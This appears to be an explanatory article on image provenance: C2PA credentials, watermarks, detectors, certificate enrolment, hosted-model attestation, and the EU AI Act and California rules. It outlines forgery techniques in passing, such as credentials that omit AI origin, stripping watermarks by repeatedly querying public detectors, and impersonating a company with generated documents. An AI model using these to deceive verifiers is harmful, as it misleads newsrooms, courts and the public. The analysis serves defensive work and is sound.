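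Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, write that high confidence isn't feasible when a conventional offline camera or recorder adds the credential. They want makers to build secure hardware into such devices. On an ordinary computer, the owner can replace any program. Secure hardware may stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop the wrong program from using it. The researchers considered phones more manageable because Android and iOS can report tampering. Seven months later, David Buchanan got a compromised Android phone to pass Android's tampering checks, so their doubts should extend to phones too.

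Young and colleagues also describe attacks that make real media look fake. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a protest uses an AI editing tool to remove a piece of litter from it. The tool correctly signs a record that AI modified the picture and adds its watermark. When the attacker posts this copy, a simple checker labels the photograph "AI-generated", even though every signature is genuine and the record is accurate. The researchers suggest showing which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

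### When the credential and the watermark disagree

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues produced the opposite error. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They signed one set with an honest credential that declared an AI origin, and another with a credential that recorded an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for the picture's source. They write that C2PA doesn't require signers to declare that AI made a picture.

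The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool described an image from the second set as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. It warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed with their own certificate. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a listed authority would remove the warning. They expect the same result from opening a watermarked AI image in Photoshop, editing it lightly and exporting it, but they didn't test that.

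The watermark remained readable throughout. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits, and the researchers counted it as present if the detector recovered at least three-quarters of them. The detector matched about half the bits in unmarked images, as expected by chance. It recovered at least 97% from marked images, or at least 90% if they had been cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. If the bits from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, the chance of it reaching the three-quarters threshold is below one in a hundred trillion.

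Their proposed check compares an image's credential with its watermark. It reports a contradiction if the credential is valid and doesn't disclose AI, but the detector finds an AI watermark. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. These were seven versions of the same 500 images, including three sets that the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded before signing.

None of the 3,500 images behind the perfect score was a photograph, so the test doesn't measure how often the check would accuse an honest photographer, such as one who used an AI tool to remove a lamp post. An attacker could also cause a false accusation by adding Pixel Seal, which is openly available, to a genuine news photograph. According to Jia and colleagues, researchers have shown that for one family of watermarks a single marked image can be enough to copy the mark. If a forger removes the watermark or uses a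 generator that never adds one, the check has nothing to compare.

A validator should compare a file's credential with its watermark even when the credential is valid. If the two disagree, it should report the disagreement instead of calling the picture fake. Young and colleagues' procedure skips the watermark once it finds a valid credential, so it would miss the contradiction. They claim only that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged, which would be true of Nemecek's images, but a member of the public who saw a high-confidence result would probably take it to mean more.

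Nemecek and colleagues would also like signing software to look for a watermark before it issues a credential. That would catch honest mistakes early, but the software would need a detector for every company's watermark. If those detectors are public, an attacker can alter a picture slightly, query the detector, and repeat until it no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues want safeguards, such as several watermarks in each picture, before companies open their detectors to everyone.

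### A stranger's photograph reaches a newsroom

When a stranger emails a newsroom a photograph of a flooded street an hour before deadline, the most likely problem is that the picture is old and shows a different flood. The next most likely is that someone seeking attention generated it with AI. A forgery by a state intelligence service is much less likely, but it would be better made.

The editor should ask for the phone's original file, because messaging apps often recompress pictures and drop their credentials. A search for earlier copies will catch many recycled photographs. Then the editor can read the credential and any watermark, and confirm the place and time with someone the sender didn't choose.

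AI detectors can help when a picture has no credential, but their accuracy figures mislead when fakes are rare. Young and colleagues speculate that good private detectors might be right about 95% of the time on pictures from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. Jia and colleagues consider a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real pictures. If a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures and ten are fakes, that detector will flag nine fakes and about ten real pictures. About half the flagged pictures would be real, so a flag justifies a phone call but is weak grounds for rejecting a picture.

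A forger could still wait for a real flood and generate a plausible view of a real street. The residents will confirm that the street flooded, and the river gauge will show the flood, but neither is evidence that the picture is real. A second photograph from a different angle, taken by somebody unconnected with the sender, tests the picture itself.

If the file has no credential, the validator should display "no credential found, origin unknown", without a red warning. If the file has one, the validator should display the device maker and the date, with a note that these don't establish what happened in front of the lens. The caption can add other evidence, for instance that a reporter spoke to two residents.

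### Image evidence for an insurer or a court

An insurer faces claimants who have a reason to lie, plenty of time, and complete control of their own phones. But unlike the newsroom, it can set conditions before anything goes wrong. Its app can request particular angles when they file a claim, then send a hash of each picture to an outside timestamp authority. This stops claimants from reusing old photographs, unless they have compromised the phone or photograph a screen.

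A garage inspection doesn't depend on the phone. Using invented figures throughout, suppose it costs £100 and catches 80% of false claims, and 2% of claims are false. Inspecting a claim then saves 1.6% of its value on average, so it pays for itself above £6,250. If cheap image generation raises the share of false claims to 5%, inspection is worthwhile above £2,500. The insurer should also inspect a few smaller claims at random, or fraudsters will keep their claims just under the limit.

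A court usually sees a photograph years later and had no say in how it was made. The most useful anchors are those neither party controlled, such as a timestamp from before the dispute began or a copy an insurer received the week the photograph was taken. The photographer can also answer questions. Both sides need the original file and the validator's full report, since the report may show that the signature didn't cover part of the file, as happened with Buchanan's lottery ticket.

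A genuine photo can still support a false claim if the owner caused the damage deliberately or blames an old dent on a new accident, and no image anchor addresses this. The tool should therefore report separately who signed the file, when the file existed, whether anyone has since revoked the certificate, and which bytes the signature covers, rather than show a single tick. Whoever decides the case can then see that none of these checks covers the cause of the damage.

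### A certificate authority enrols a company it has never met

A camera maker in another country applies for a signing certificate. The certificate authority (CA) receives a letter appointing the applicant and an email from the company's domain, and sees a random string published on the company's website. The CA also finds the company in the official register and holds a video call with the applicant.

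An impostor who has taken over the company's domain can provide all five pieces of evidence. They can use the domain for the email and the random string, and a generative model for the letter and the face. They can also cite the register entry, which is public and describes a real company.

The CA needs evidence that doesn't depend on the domain. It can post a code to the company's registered address and call a number listed in an independent directory. It can read the chip in the applicant's passport and check the name against the officers listed in the company register. It can also notify the other officers and wait ten days before issuing the certificate, so the real company has time to object. An impostor might first file a change of address with the register, so the CA should check when the address last changed.

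These steps take perhaps an afternoon of work and a fortnight of waiting, which is reasonable for a company but far too slow for enrolling thousands of individuals. They also don't catch a dishonest officer who really works at the company, or a company registered under a name close to a well-known one. The validator should therefore show the country, registration number and domain beside the company's name, with the date and method of the check. It shouldn't rely on a logo, which an impostor can copy.

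### A firm rents a model on another company's servers

Suppose a law firm pays a hosting company to run a particular open model on its clients' documents. The firm's choice of anchor depends on which dishonest act worries it most.

A customer who fears that the host will substitute a cheaper model can send test questions at random and have an auditor re-run a sample of past queries. Neither check relies on the server's hardware. But these checks don't keep the customer's documents secret, because a host can run the correct model and still copy them.

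For secrecy, the firm needs attestation from the server's chips. It should count reports from the main processor and the graphics chip as one anchor, because in the TEE.fail attack one cheap device defeated both. It should add an anchor that fails for other reasons, such as a large host's signed statement that the machine is in the host's own building. The firm can also keep its most sensitive documents on its own computers, which it must secure itself but which the host's staff can't reach.

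The firm still can't rule out a technician who opens the machine, or a single altered answer that the auditor's sample misses. Its monitoring screen should show the hash of the model file and the account that signed it, the time of the last attestation, the owner of the machine, and how many sampled answers matched. Each item needs a date, because "verified" means little if the check was in March and researchers broke that processor in April.

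### A government that signs its own announcements

A publisher that vouches for its own material has a simpler task than a newsroom judging a stranger's photograph. On 6 October 2026 Government Communications, the UK government's communications body, announced a trial of Content Credentials lasting a few weeks. It is signing some of its digital content so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers can confirm it came from the government. It recommends free tools such as Adobe's Inspect for checking the credentials, and had no results to report at the time.

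Here the reader relies on the government for both the content and the signature. That is reasonable because the question is whether the government issued the statement, not whether the statement is true.

Government Communications didn't name the issuer of its certificates, so readers don't know which issuer to expect, and an attacker who broke into any listed authority could impersonate the agency, as in the DigiNotar case. The government could protect itself by publishing a hash of its certificate on its own website, where people already expect to find it. The choice of tool also matters, because Inspect has passed a file signed under a revoked Nikon certificate and might do the same for one signed with a stolen government key.

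Because a publisher controls everything it publishes, it can also make a missing credential informative, which a camera maker can't easily do. Suppose a viewer thinks an unsigned video of a minister is as likely to be fake as genuine, and that fakes never have the government's credential. If the government signs 10% of its videos, the missing credential only lowers the chance that the video is genuine from 50% to 47%. If it signs 99% and no website removes the credentials, the chance falls to 1%. But if websites remove half of them, the chance is still 34%. The trial covers only some content, so for now viewers should draw almost no conclusion from a missing credential. Looking for the same video on the government's own website is a better test.

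### Who bears the cost of stricter checks

A person who films police violence may be in danger if the file reveals the time, the place or the phone. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA, in its own assessment of harms, acknowledges that its system could cause people to lose control of their personal information and could be used to suppress speech. C2PA replies that people should be able to opt in and that its rules let them remove sensitive details. The World Privacy Forum answers that products may override these protections.

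A newsroom can reduce the danger by checking the witness's original in private and publishing a copy without the personal details under its own signature. Readers then rely on the newsroom instead of the phone. This works well if the newsroom can protect its files, but a court or the police may still be able to demand them.

Requiring more anchors also excludes more honest people. If 80% of genuine photographers could pass each of two unrelated checks, only 64% would pass both. An organisation could exclude fewer people by accepting any two checks out of five, but a forger would then attack the easiest two. It makes more sense to reserve strict combinations for decisions where an error would do serious harm. Small software makers outside the trust list still depend on users to add their certificates by hand.

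The keepers of a trust list can downgrade every picture signed under an entry by deleting it, so a government could pressure them to discredit an opposition newspaper. The argument for central lists is that somebody must be able to remove an issuer quickly, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. The keepers could still publish their reasons and hear appeals, with an emergency exception for break-ins. They could also follow IPTC in refusing to remove publishers for editorial reasons.

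Credentials can also harm people who don't use them. Young and colleagues expect that as credentials spread, people may grow more sceptical of media without them, including footage of human rights abuses from people with no suitable device. They suggest that tools might then tell viewers that nobody can confirm the file's origin. This is hard to reconcile with their main advice to show the public only high-confidence results. A tool that followed that advice strictly would show nothing for most honest pictures, and viewers would have to guess why.

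Jia and colleagues offer a better approach, which is to distinguish between the reasons a credential may be missing or invalid, such as a camera that never issued one, a file that lost it, a revocation, or a conflict between two records. But a validator often can't tell from the file whether it ever had a credential, unless a watermark leads to a stored record. Without such a record, the validator can report only "no credential found", and the accompanying text should explain that most genuine pictures don't have one.

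### Whether the law names an anchor

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark their systems' output so that machines can detect it. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December for systems already on the market. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that it generally requires at least two layers of marking, including metadata with a digital signature and a timestamp. Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which would make the comparison that Nemecek and colleagues propose much easier.

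Neither Article 50 nor the code specifies whose signature a verifier should accept. IPTC (2026) notes that the code doesn't name C2PA, although IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the code's description. This largely leaves the choice of anchor to the companies that signed the code, which include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (European Commission, 2026).

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). A 2025 amendment added duties for large online platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028. It requires platforms to look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body (BillSponsor, *California Assembly Bill 853*), but it doesn't name an anchor. Young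 and colleagues warned that this wording could lead platforms to display ordinary camera metadata, which is unsigned and can be edited by anyone.

The state has since changed the law again. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September, extends the Act to AI systems with fewer than a million monthly users and rewrites the detection and provenance duties. A company planning for 2027 should work from the amended text, because guides written before October describe the old rules.
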